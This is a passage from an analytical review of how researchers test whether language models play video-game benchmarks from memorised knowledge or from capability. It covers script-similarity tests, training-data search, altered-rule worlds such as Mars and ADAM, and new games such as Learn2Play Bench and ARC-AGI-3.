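| GPT-4.1 | 0.755 | 0.812 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.659 | 0.780 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.491 | 0.734 | 0 |

The top scores are good evidence of exposure, but the lower ones are harder to interpret. When Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Llama 4 Maverick tried to write the first case, their text was closer to the script of the second (0.719 and 0.594). The models may have mixed up the cases or written a generic trial.

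Across all eleven models, similarity and game score rose together, with a correlation of 0.773 on a scale from −1 to 1. *lmgame-Bench* takes this as a sign that memorisation partly explains the high scores. But a more capable model tends to be better at both recalling text and reasoning about evidence, so similarity and score would rise together even if no model used its memory during play. *Lmgame Bench*, a set of slides on the same project by Hu, Huo and colleagues, reports that models' ranks on *Ace Attorney* correlate with their ranks on language tests, which fits that explanation. Memory of the script was also not enough to play well, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced the two cases about as closely as o1 did but scored 6 to o1's 26.

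### Whether new names and wording remove the advantage

The *lmgame-Bench* researchers then tried to stop models from using what they remembered. They replaced the names of people and objects with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and paraphrased the background and the key contradictions. They also told the models to forget the game, justify each action by cause, evidence and effect, and assess whether they were acting from memory or reasoning.

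They compared the results before and after the changes on six models. The correlation between similarity and game score fell from 0.870 to 0.617, and the *p*-value rose from 0.024 to 0.192. A correlation of 0.617 is still fairly strong, although the paper concludes that the correlation "disappears". It isn't statistically significant because, with only six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to reach the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05. With all eleven models, 0.617 would have been significant, at about *p* = 0.04.

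Six models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By the standard method, which assumes roughly bell-shaped data, the 95% confidence interval around 0.617 runs from −0.39 to 0.95. That range includes both zero and the original 0.870, so the changes may have removed the effect of memory, reduced it or done nothing. Hu and colleagues are more cautious in their slides, writing that the drop "suggests a reduction in memorization effects".

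The researchers also had o3 rate the models' reasoning and found that models with better ratings ranked higher in the modified game. However, o3 was one of the six models, so it was rating itself and its competitors. A model that remembers the solution may also be able to write a convincing justification for it.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) also changed the names in *Ace Attorney* to prevent contamination in *Orak*, their benchmark of twelve video games, but they did not compare models' text with the script. In their sample prompt, the victim is now "Ms. Foxtrot", but the evidence still includes a record that her building had no electricity from noon to 6 p.m. on the day of the crime, and the man who found her body is still a newspaper salesman. The model is also told that it is in an "Ace Attorney-style trial". A model that knew the game's first case could probably recognise it from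 those details.

The two benchmarks rank some models differently. With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 in *lmgame-Bench* and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 8. With the aliases in *Orak*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 81.9 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.7. Gemini had reproduced the script more closely, so the aliases could have removed an advantage it had from memory. But *Orak* also used only tasks from the first case, gave models a different harness and awarded points for finishing in fewer steps, and any of these could explain the reversal. Running the same models on the same tasks with and without the aliases would isolate the effect of the names.

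### Matching level descriptions and screenshots

*lmgame-Bench* also applied text matching to *Super Mario Bros.* The researchers took a fan wiki's description of the first level, World 1-1, and compared it with descriptions written by five models. The model closest to the wiki, o3, reached a similarity of 0.753. This is lower than the 0.845 similarity between the wiki's descriptions of two different levels, World 1-1 and World 1-2, though it would have been well above the baseline in the *Ace Attorney* test. The researchers concluded that the models had not memorised the text.

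That is reasonable if it means the exact text. It doesn't show that the models had never read about the level, because the two wiki descriptions share a style as well as a subject. A model could describe the pipes and enemies in the right order, but in its own style, and still score below 0.845. When describing World 1-2, four of the five models produced a text closer to the description of World 1-1. They may have fallen back on the more famous level, which would be a sign of exposure to the game.

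In an image-based test, the researchers shuffled the first ten frames of World 1-1 and had six models put them back in order, 15 times each. They scored the results with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of frames. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) ÷ 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a τ of 0.458, so it put about 73% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Llama 4 Maverick got about 51%. A model can order the frames without remembering the level, since Mario normally runs to the right and the scenery moves past him. It could also fail because it reads images badly, even if it had seen a lot of the game.

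The models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher at playing, with a correlation of −0.709 (negative because rank 1 is the best). This was not statistically significant with six models, and *lmgame-Bench* concludes that contamination from images is negligible. A similar correlation, −0.700, remained between script similarity and rank in *Ace Attorney* after the changes. In both cases there are too few data to tell whether the effect is real.

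The researchers did not test the other four games (2048, Tetris, Candy Crush and Sokoban), arguing that these have so many possible positions that overlap with the training data is negligible. That may be true of exact positions but not of advice. The standard tip for 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, is to keep the largest tile in a corner, and one of the *lmgame-Bench* prompts includes it. Park and colleagues gave o3 only the rules of 2048 and observed it arranging tiles much as experienced players do. They write that reasoning models "implicitly discovered" such strategies, but the model could equally have remembered them from a guide. Comparing its text with a script or its board with recorded positions would not show which it did.

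Text matching is most useful when a game has a long, distinctive script. For a game without a story, such as MicroRTS, the nearest equivalent is to have the model continue a table from the game's wiki.

### Searching the training data

The tests so far infer exposure from what a model writes. When a developer publishes the training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models, a researcher can search it for the game. But reading through trillions of words for each search would take far too long.

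The search tool infini-gram avoids this with an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all the places where "MicroRTS" occurs are next to each other. To count them, the program finds the first and last entries in that block and calculates how many entries the block contains. Each search step halves the remaining list, so finding each end of the block in a list of a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

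OLMoTrace, a related tool from the same institute, finds long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. If an OLMo model described the light unit in a sentence copied from the MicroRTS wiki, OLMoTrace could find the page. It would help much less with a bare "250", which occurs in many unrelated documents. Even a long match shows only that the text was in the training data, not that the model learned the answer from it.

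Counts of a game's name can be too high or too low. "MicroRTS" is easy to search for because it has no other common meaning, but most pages that contain "cleanup" have nothing to do with the research game. MicroRTS is also written "μRTS", and the first character may be the Greek letter mu or the micro sign. These look the same in most fonts but are different characters to a computer, so a search for one misses the other. A count of zero is convincing only if the researcher has tried every name and spelling.

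A positive count can also mislead, because a page may name a game without saying anything useful about it. Many papers mention MicroRTS only in a list of test beds. Kandpal and colleagues found that, for trivia questions, even documents containing both the subject and the answer often don't connect the two. A researcher who wants to know whether a model could have learned the cost of a light unit has to search for the game's name near the relevant words and read a sample of the results.

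With such counts, a researcher could estimate *r*, the recall rate after exposure, from many games instead of a single thinly documented one. The researcher could ask an open model matched questions about games with anywhere from zero to many thousands of mentions in its training data. Scores on games with a few dozen relevant documents would estimate *r* for thinly documented games, and scores on games with none would give the guess rate. The estimates would apply best to models of similar size and training.

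None of the eight models in the MicroRTS quiz has public training data. Two have public weights, but researchers cannot search weights for a word. They can instead search a public collection of web pages. Finding the game there makes it more likely that a model saw it in training, but the search cannot confirm or rule out exposure, because developers filter web data and add other sources.

### Why statistical membership tests are unreliable

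A membership test tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it has seen. The simplest test therefore measures how well the model predicts a passage of *T* tokens, using the average loss:

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token *t* | the tokens before it)

A low loss means the model assigned the passage a high probability, and a passage counts as seen in this test if its loss falls below some threshold.

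A passage can also be easy or hard to predict for reasons other than whether the model trained on it. A rulebook full of stock phrases may have a low loss even if the model has never seen it, and a table of arbitrary numbers may have a high loss even if the model saw it once among trillions of words. More elaborate tests try to correct for this by comparing the passage with similar text that the model can't have seen, usually because it was written after training ended. But newer text also differs in topics and vocabulary, so the test may detect a passage's date instead of whether the model trained on it.

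A correct verdict that a page was not in the training data can also mislead if its contents were copied elsewhere. If a programmer pasted the unit costs from the MicroRTS wiki into the notes for another project, a model could learn them without training on the wiki page. The test also requires the probability that the model assigns to each token of the passage, which many commercial services don't reveal. A quiz requires only the model's answers, so researchers can use it on models that they can only query.

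## Whether knowing the facts matters to playing the game

Even if a researcher could prove that a model had never read about a game, the argument behind the familiarity probe would still depend on the premise that a model to which the game is new cannot be playing from memory, so its play shows capability. The evidence for this is mixed, because some models have known a game's facts and played badly, while others have lacked the facts and played well.

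### The MicroRTS leaderboard

After the quiz, Cui and colleagues had the eight models play each other in Skill-RTS, where a model gives commands in words and ordinary code carries them out, so the model never has to find a path or aim an attack. The planner discards any line that names a command or detail that doesn't exist.

Each model played ten games against each of the other seven, five as Blue and five as Red. A win added one point to a model's score and a loss subtracted one.

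| Model | Matches won (of 70) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.7% | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.9% | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.0% | −4 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 35.7% | −15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.6% | −18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.0% | −25 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 18.6% | −25 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model with a perfect quiz score, came sixth at playing the game. Its knowledge didn't help, probably because every model had the game manual in its prompt. The manual answers the first quiz question and probably the others too, so the models didn't need to know those facts beforehand to play.

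The quiz could still be useful as a sign of exposure to the game. Cui and colleagues wanted a game for which the models had not learned experts' plans, and a model that doesn't know the unit costs has probably not read much strategy either. Claude's result doesn't suggest that exposure helped, but it can't rule that out, because nobody can run the same model without its exposure to see whether it would have done even worse.

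The ranking is also less reliable than you would expect from 70 matches per model. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes their choices nearly repeatable, and 18 of the 56 five-match series ended 5–0. Claude scored +3 as Blue and −21 as Red, even though the map was symmetrical, its factual knowledge was the same on both sides, and Blue had almost no advantage across all the models.

Running the matches with and without the manual would show how much the facts matter, but Cui and colleagues don't report such a test. They did vary how much strategic advice four of the models received when playing five scripted programs. Some prompts included two sample plans written for the map used in the matches, and some included experts' tips, such as attacking the enemy's barracks first. The sample plans raised the scores of Qwen2-72B, DeepSeek V2.5 and GPT-4o mini by about 3.8 points on average,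 on a scale that appears to run from −5 to 5. With both plans and tips, Qwen2-72B and DeepSeek V2.5 outscored CoacAI, the program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition. These models already had the rules in their prompts, so they had lacked knowledge of how to play well.

GPT-4o didn't follow this pattern, and its score fell by 1.4 points with the sample plans. Cui and colleagues suggest that clear instructions were enough for a more advanced model and that examples may have hindered it. GPT-4o may also have already had a good plan, either worked out itself or remembered from similar games.

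### The Pokémon playthroughs

Prior knowledge seems to have mattered a great deal to Ashok and colleagues' Pokémon agent, which was given no manual. In *Pokémon Red*, the agent planned the scene with Professor Oak on its first frame, and later collected a parcel for him from a shop in the next city and took it back to his laboratory. It then got stuck because its long-term memory failed and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon when it already had one. In *Pokémon Brown*, the same agent never left the starting town. It got its first Pokémon quickly in *Crystal* but never got one in *Prism*.

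The agent's design suggests why. It starts with the name of the game and a list of milestones common to the series: a first Pokémon, eight badges and the championship. As it plays, it builds a map from its moves between places. To progress in *Brown*, it had to notice from this map that the starting town had an exit it hadn't used. In *Red* it could skip that step because it already knew where to go. Its knowledge of *Red* may also have misled it in *Brown*. The professor's laboratory in *Red* is in the starting town, and the agent searched the houses in *Brown*'s starting town, as a player expecting the same layout would.

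This contrast comes from one agent using one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the team doesn't report repeated runs. The agent got a first Pokémon in both official games and in neither hack. If its two successes had been distributed at random among the four games, there would have been a one in six chance that both were in the official ones. The first Pokémon is also further away in *Brown* than in *Red*. Gemini 3.6 Flash was not among the four models that took the Pokémon quiz, so nobody has measured how much it knew about either hack. The failure in *Brown* could therefore have causes other than missing knowledge.

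Giving the agent a short guide to *Brown* and running it again would help show whether missing knowledge was the obstacle. If the agent then left town, it probably was. *FlashAdventure* reports a similar test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two browser games. In a Sherlock Holmes mystery, the model reached one milestone in 1,000 turns on its own. When the researchers gave it hints from a walkthrough each time it stalled, such as talking to the newspaper seller on Main Street, it finished the game in 758 turns, so most of the difficulty had been knowing what to do. That was little of the difficulty in *Computer Office Escape*, where the model failed to reach even the first milestone with hints because it couldn't solve the visual puzzles they pointed it to.

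The failure in *Brown* also doesn't show that current models can't play a game without prior knowledge of it. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that are much simpler than a Pokémon game but whose rules the player has to discover. The *PRO-LONG* agent could write code and search a complete log of everything it had seen. With Claude Fable 5, it scored 97.4%, counting the better of two runs, on a measure that compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a human takes.

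### The knowing-doing gap

A model can also know facts about a game but fail to use them. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) described this gap in NetHack, where the player descends through more than 50 dungeon levels and death is permanent. The program generates a new dungeon for each game, so a model can't memorise a route, but it can learn the rules and general advice from the many guides.

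Models often left the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game at once, although they correctly described this consequence when asked in a separate conversation. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, which it identified as very dangerous when asked. Models also died from overeating, even though the prompt advised against it. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with average progress of about 1.5%. The progress score converts the depth a player reached and the character's experience into the share of human games that were won from that point.

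Agents have since become much better at NetHack. Fox and colleagues report a best episode of 25.7% in a single run, and 40.8% when an agent played five games in a row on the same random seed and kept its log. These are best results, so they aren't directly comparable with o1-preview's average. Comparing the same agent with and without the searchable log is more useful. Adding the log raised scores by up to 2.2 times without changing what the model had learned about NetHack in training. Much of the difficulty had been in keeping track of long games and learning from earlier deaths, which a quiz on the rules doesn't test.

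The term "knowing-doing gap" covers at least two kinds of failure. In the rotten-food case, the model can state the fact but doesn't use it when needed. In other cases, the model names the right action but can't carry it out. *VideoGameBench* (2025) describes how Llama 4 Maverick noted that a door was to the bottom left and later wrote that it should go down to the door and leave the room. It then kept pressing "down" without first lining the character up with the door. Ashok and colleagues found similar problems when they tested models on short tasks, such as catching a fish, in games including *Red*. Gemma 4 31B, which got 60% on the *Red* quiz, completed 38.8% of the *Red* tasks.

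A quiz in a separate conversation can't distinguish these failures. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) comes closer. In it, Gemma2 27B chose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, using a standard method called UCB, which adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far. The bonus shrinks as the player tries that option more often. The model had to calculate these values before choosing. The researchers checked the calculation separately from the choice, and classed each choice as optimal, greedy (the best of the options already tried) or neither. If the model calculates correctly and then chooses badly, forgetting can't be the explanation, because the values are in the text it has just written.

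The gap appears even when a model learns the facts during play. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models complete tasks in 30 newly generated text worlds and then answer questions about them, such as where an object was or which key fitted a lock. GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks, 69%, but scored only 50% on the quiz, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% and scored 59%. The marking may have contributed to this reversal, because the researchers treated a question as unanswerable for any agent that had not seen enough to answer it. An agent that explored little could therefore have earned credit by recognising that it didn't know.

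### What the FlashAdventure answers show

*FlashAdventure* also reports a knowing-doing gap, since GPT-4o showed more sign of exposure than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the paper's ten questions but played worse. With the same harness and the same tool for locating things on the screen, Claude reached 6.6% of the milestones across all 34 games and GPT-4o reached 4.6%. Neither finished a game. This evidence is weaker, because a two-point difference between different models can't show much about whether knowing the answers helps.

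The knowledge involved was also slight. GPT-4o drew the right conclusion but acted wrongly in only one case, which concerned a tent in *Camping Room Escape*. The question was what colour the tent was, whether the player could enter it and what was inside. The expected answer was that it was yellow-green, that the player could enter and that it held a sheet of paper. A model that had never read about the game might well guess that a player can enter a tent in a room-escape game.

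The same ten questions give clearer evidence of the opposite gap, where a model plays correctly without having known the answer. GPT-4o reached seven of the situations in play and acted correctly in five, though it had not drawn the right conclusion about any of those five beforehand. Claude acted correctly in four of seven after getting every question wrong. One question was where a bee was hidden in a picture. A model that had never seen the game could not answer from memory, but it could find the bee by looking at the screen. Players can learn many of the facts they need from the game itself, which is another reason a low quiz score doesn't predict poor play.

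### Strategy that carries over from other games

A model that can't recall any of a game's statistics can still play largely from memory, because its training text describes similar games. Someone who has played StarCraft II but doesn't know what a light unit costs in MicroRTS will still expect to collect resources first, build soldiers and perhaps attack before the opponent is ready.

It helps to distinguish three kinds of remembered knowledge:

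| What the model remembers | Example | Can a factual quiz detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the game | A base in MicroRTS takes 250 time units to build | Yes, if the model can recall them |
| Solutions to the game | Walking out of the first town in *Red* triggers the scene with Professor Oak | Only if the questions cover the steps |
| Strategy from similar games | Build up income, then attack early | No, because a model can know it without having read about this game |

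Cui and colleagues' quiz tested only facts. Ashok and colleagues came closer to testing solutions, since they asked what triggers events and how places connect. Neither quiz on the niche game could show how much general strategy a model brought to it.

This is a particular problem for the MicroRTS experiment. Cui and colleagues avoided StarCraft II partly because models had learned experts' plans for it, but if those plans also work in MicroRTS, models can still use them there. The models averaged about 80% on the StarCraft II questions. Cui and colleagues used this score to show that MicroRTS was comparatively unfamiliar, but it is also a sign that the models knew a closely related game well.

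It is unclear how much the models used that knowledge. GPT-4o began one match by harvesting from the nearest mineral field and later, with more resources, planned a barracks. That looks like standard strategy, but the prompt may have suggested the opening, because its example of the plan format began with harvesting and then produced a unit. The prompt also included an instruction to attack with everything once the model had no resources and the map had no mineral fields left.

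Knowing general strategy isn't enough to win either. Two of the scripted opponents attack early. WorkerRush keeps producing workers and sends all but one to fight, while LightRush waits until it can build a barracks and produce light soldiers. WorkerRush averaged 1.8 points, compared with 0.91 for the language models across all versions of the prompt. LightRush scored below the models' average. A model that remembered only "attack early" would still have to work out which attack suited the map.

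### Training on games after pretraining

Models can also learn a game, or a type of game, by playing it after pretraining. A factual quiz might miss this practice, just as it might miss training on recorded matches. *AutoMem* (2026), for example, includes a training stage for an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and tests on Crafter, NetHack and smaller games based on NetHack. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial model has practiced a particular game.

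Ashok and colleagues provide some evidence on whether such practice carries over. They let Gemma 4 31B learn from the first game in each of five series, without demonstrations or game-specific rewards. They then tested it on 50 short tasks in that game and 50 in another game from the same series. They compared three methods.

In the first method, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the next screen, so that the agent could compare the likely results of pressing different buttons. This lowered the average success rate by 3.4%. In the second, the agent set itself tasks, practised them and trained on the attempts it judged successful. The average success rate fell from 40.7% to 22.6%, and the fall was always larger in the game the agent had not trained on. After training on *Pokémon Red*, for example, its success rate in *Pokémon Crystal* dropped from 36% to 4%. The researchers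 suspect that the agent misjudged its own attempts and so learned from failures.

The third method left Gemma's weights unchanged. A separate program explored each training game in search of unusual screens, and Gemma turned the results into a written guide. The guides mostly explained controls, such as pushing a bomb in *Bomberman Quest* by walking into it instead of pressing a button. With a guide to *Quest*, the success rate in *Bomberman Pocket* rose from 72% to 88%. In *The Sword of Hope 2* it rose from 66% to 72%. But the success rate fell in *Crystal* and in both *Deja Vu* games, and the average across all ten games rose only slightly, from 40.7% to 41.5%.

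Experience with one game can therefore help a model play a sequel, but being in the same series does not guarantee that it will. These experiments tested one fairly small model with limited practice, so they are weak evidence about a model that has read millions of pages about strategy games. They do show that experience with one game can hurt performance in another as well as help it, so the effect is hard to estimate from how similar the two games look.

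### Is transfer capability or memory?

There is a good case for counting transfer as capability. People rarely start a new game from nothing either, and we don't accuse a chess player of cheating for learning a new board game quickly. A player who remembers a general strategy still has to recognise that it applies, fit it to the map and change it when the opponent does something unexpected. If "capability" means solving a problem whose answer the model has not memorised, a model that uses general strategy can still meet that definition.

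The case for counting a model's existing plans and expectations as memory depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A test of whether a model can devise a plan from the rules shows little if the model already has a suitable plan and only has to fill in the names of the units. In an experiment on learning from experience, such as Ashok and colleagues' playthroughs, any useful expectation the agent starts with reduces what it has to learn.

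GPT-4o's results in MicroRTS are good evidence that it could use a supplied manual and ready-made commands to beat other models at a little-documented strategy game. They are much weaker evidence that it worked out its strategy from the manual. The quiz score doesn't show where the strategy came from, because a model that has never read about MicroRTS could still know how to play strategy games. Testing this requires a game in which the usual strategy loses, so that a model has to notice the difference and find another plan.

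## Changing the rules or writing a new game

A researcher who wants a game that a model can't play from memory can change the rules of an existing game or write a new one. The new rules did not exist when the model's training ended, so nobody has to measure whether it has read them. Both options take far more work than writing a quiz, partly because someone has to make sure that people can play the game. Low scores are also harder to interpret, because new rules can make a game more difficult as well as less familiar.

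### The altered worlds of Mars

Tang and colleagues wrote their Crafter quiz for Mars, a set of worlds based on Crafter but with altered rules. Mars changes three kinds of rules. Terrain rules cover where things are and what happens when the player walks on them. When these change, trees may grow near sand and lava may be harmless. Survival rules cover creatures, food and drink, and changing them may make a cow attack. Task rules cover how the player gets materials and builds things. In one world, mining stone yields diamonds, and building a table takes two diamonds.

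Random changes can easily make a game impossible. If cutting wood requires a wooden pickaxe and making the pickaxe requires wood, the player can never get either. The team's software therefore checks that every achievement can be reached from the starting position, and simulates the whole sequence to make sure the world contains enough of each material.

The team tested an early 2024 version of GPT-4 with ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The agent earned one point for each achievement, plus or minus 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost. For comparison, the team also tested DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program that learns by trial and error and was not trained on text. They trained it separately in each world for a million steps.

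| Rules changed | GPT-4 agent's reward | DreamerV3's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Crafter) | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Tasks | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and tasks | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Survival and tasks | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| All three | 0.7 | 5.1 |

When all three kinds of rules changed, the GPT-4 agent lost 91% of its reward, and DreamerV3, which had no memory of Crafter to rely on, lost 56%. That world must therefore be harder in itself, so the GPT-4 agent's loss is not enough to show that its original 7.7 came from memory. In four of the seven altered worlds, the GPT-4 agent kept a larger share of its original reward than DreamerV3 did.

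The case for memory is strongest in the world with changed survival and task rules. DreamerV3 kept 83% of its reward there and the GPT-4 agent only 19%, so the world was not much harder for a player that had learned its rules. The GPT-4 agent had far less opportunity to learn them, because it did not have a million steps of practice and could see only a short stretch of its recent history. It could discover that stone yields diamonds and then lose the record of that discovery. This mattered less in ordinary Crafter, where the agent's expectations were mostly right.

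The fall therefore suggests that the agent depended on those expectations, whether they came from Crafter, Minecraft or common sense. But the team tested only one world for each combination of changes, so something peculiar to that world could have caused part of the fall.

False expectations can also make a model play worse than it would with no expectations. If the rules are changed so that cows attack, a player who thinks cows are food will still walk up to one. Scores in a game with altered rules may therefore understate how well a model would play a game that was only unfamiliar.

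### Supplying the true rules

Tang and colleagues found that giving the model the rules made little difference in ordinary Crafter, and they ran the same test in one altered world. The comparison helps to distinguish not knowing the rules from having trouble using them.

| | Reward without rules | Reward with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Survival and task rules changed | 1.5 | 4.9 |

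The agent's reward was 6.2 points lower in the altered world than in the ordinary game when it wasn't given the rules, and 3.0 points lower when it was given the rules in both. Not knowing the rules therefore explains about half of the 6.2-point gap.

That share depends on the measure. The team also reports a score that combines the success rates of the 22 achievements, adjusting for their difficulty. By that score, giving the agent the rules narrows the gap from 6.7 percentage points to 2.4, so missing knowledge explains nearly two thirds of it. DreamerV3 scored slightly higher in this altered world than in ordinary Crafter, 15.9% against 14.2%.

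The agent had been given the facts, so the remaining gap is between knowing them and acting on them. Tang and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of understanding and applying rules that contradict common sense. If they are right, the experiment underestimates how much the agent's expectations helped it in ordinary Crafter, because supplying a counterintuitive rule helps a model less than a rule that matches what it already expects.

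The team's own agent tried to work out the rules itself. After each subgoal, it wrote down the rules it had inferred, and it kept these notes over five practice episodes. In the world with changed survival and task rules, it earned 3.3, about halfway between the plain agent and the one given the true rules. But GPT-4 judged that its notes covered only about 28% of the true rules. These results are for a 2024 model and can't be used to predict how a current one would do in the same worlds.

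### Changed recipes in Minecraft

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) combined a quiz on Minecraft recipes with a test in which they changed the recipes. They removed some of the steps that lead to diamonds and added others, so that an agent following a Minecraft guide would make mistakes.

The agent, also called ADAM, learns recipes by experiment. It sees its actions only as letters, so it can't infer what they do from their names. It tries an action several times while carrying every item it has found, and records which items disappear and which appear. A language model then guesses which items were necessary, and the agent checks the guess by removing those items one at a time. If the model guessed that making planks requires a log and a crafting table, the agent would find that it can make planks without the table, and would drop the table from the recipe.

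With the changed recipes, ADAM was the only agent tested that got diamonds within the step limit. The others got no further than raw iron, which ADAM reached 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier method. ADAM had an advantage in ordinary Minecraft too, where it got diamonds 2.2 times as fast.

This design is informative because it checks the model's guesses. The prompt told the model that it was analysing Minecraft and gave it the item names, so its first guess could still come from memory. But a remembered recipe with an unnecessary item would fail the removal test, and one missing a necessary item would not work. The result is weaker evidence about the other agents, which may have failed because their harnesses gave them no systematic way to test a recipe, not because their models were unable to infer one. ADAM could also start its practice runs with any items it had already found, which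 makes such tests much easier than in normal play.

### Twenty new games with hidden rules

With a new game, testers don't have to undo what a model knows about an old one. For Learn2Play Bench, Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts. In another, the player must assign guests to rooms in a haunted inn without breaking unstated taboos. An agent plays each game for five episodes, or ten if it is one of the five hardest. In half of the games, details such as the menu or the guests change between episodes, but the rules stay the same.

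The main measure of improvement is learning gain. The team first converts each score to a percentage of a reference score, which for 14 of the games is an exact value backed by a solver or a proof. Learning gain is then

average of the last *k* episodes − average of the first *k* episodes

where *k* is 2 for a five-episode game and 3 for a ten-episode game. In one run of GemForge, a game about combining ingredients into gems, Claude Opus 5 scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. The reference score is 791, so the learning gain was (83 − 63.5) ÷ 791, or about 2.5 percentage points. The agent had stopped improving at about a tenth of the reference score. After a single failed combination, its notes told it never to try many others.

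To find out how much agents learn from earlier episodes, the team ran three models with and without a complete record of those episodes.

| Model | Average score, no memory | Learning gain, no memory | Average score, full record | Learning gain, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 31.9 | +0.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6 | −5.1 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 30.5 | −0.1 | 37.3 | +5.9 |

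Without memory between episodes, none of the models improved. Claude Opus 5's change of −5.1 points is most likely due to chance, since each model had only three trials per game, so differences of about five points between agents mean little. The model couldn't have been misled by something it learned in an earlier episode, because it remembered nothing from earlier episodes. Later versions of the changing games could have been harder, but the other two models' scores stayed level on the same games.

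Claude Opus 5's learning gain rose from −5.1 to 21.3 points when it played through OpenCode, a harness made for programming. Memory explains only part of this improvement, because OpenCode also let the model run calculations and check plans with code. The comparison in the table isolates the effect of memory better, and it shows that adding the record of earlier episodes raised the learning gain by 16.5 points.

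Changing a game's details between episodes shows whether an agent learned a rule or just remembered an answer. Li and colleagues ran these games again with the same details in every episode. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per episode when the details stayed the same and 3.5 when they changed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 4.9 and 2.2, so more than half of its improvement in the unchanged games depended on seeing the same situation again. The interaction logs show how an agent can rely on repetition in this way. GPT-5 Mini sometimes kept serving the king the first dish on the menu, even though the menu changed and he had rejected dishes in that position before.

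### What a first attempt reveals that a quiz cannot

When a model has no memory between episodes, every episode is a first attempt. Its average score measures how well it plays using the knowledge and skills it already has and what it works out during that episode. The three models averaged 31 to 37% of the reference score on games that nobody had written about. A respectable score on an obscure game is therefore weak evidence that a model has read about it.

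First attempts can also reveal knowledge that a quiz would miss, such as a remembered route, practice during training or strategy from similar games. But a good first attempt doesn't show why the model did well. It may have read about the game or know a similar one, or the game may be easy. Comparing runs with and without memory narrows the possibilities. If a model starts near the maximum score and memory adds nothing, it probably had little to learn. If it starts low and improves only with memory, it learned something from playing that it didn't know at the start. If its score stays low, the game may be new to it, or it may know the rules but fail to use them.

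Human players can help show whether a game is easy. Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 students play each game. The students scored 31.2 on average, about the same as the models' first attempts, although the students could remember earlier episodes. The peak scores of the best student in each game averaged 84.3, but each of those students was the highest scorer among more than 20 people.

The same method would work for MicroRTS or a fan-made Pokémon game. A researcher could run several matches with the agent's notes erased after each one, then repeat them with the notes kept. This would take much longer than asking ten questions, but it would measure the knowledge and skill the model starts with when it plays, rather than the facts it can recite.

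### ARC-AGI-3 and its hidden games

The most ambitious attempt to guarantee that games are unfamiliar is ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which the PRO-LONG agent did well. The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to make 135 games, according to its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and can take a handful of actions, but gets no instructions and has to work out both the goal and the rules.

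The designers tried to keep out everything that a player could know from reading. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The designers also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

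The foundation published only 25 of the games. It keeps 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two finished. Checking that the games were fair was expensive, because testers got $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed.

A model's score on a level is the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the model takes, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Later levels also count more than early ones. A model can therefore complete more than 1% of the levels and still get a total score below 1%.

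When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%, but today's leading models score close to 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the 99.9% that other researchers cite for that model, but also reports 62.7% for the same model in a different harness. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table combines the foundation's figures with those on ARC Prize's *Results* page and the standard-harness scores that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports for the three newest models.

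| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

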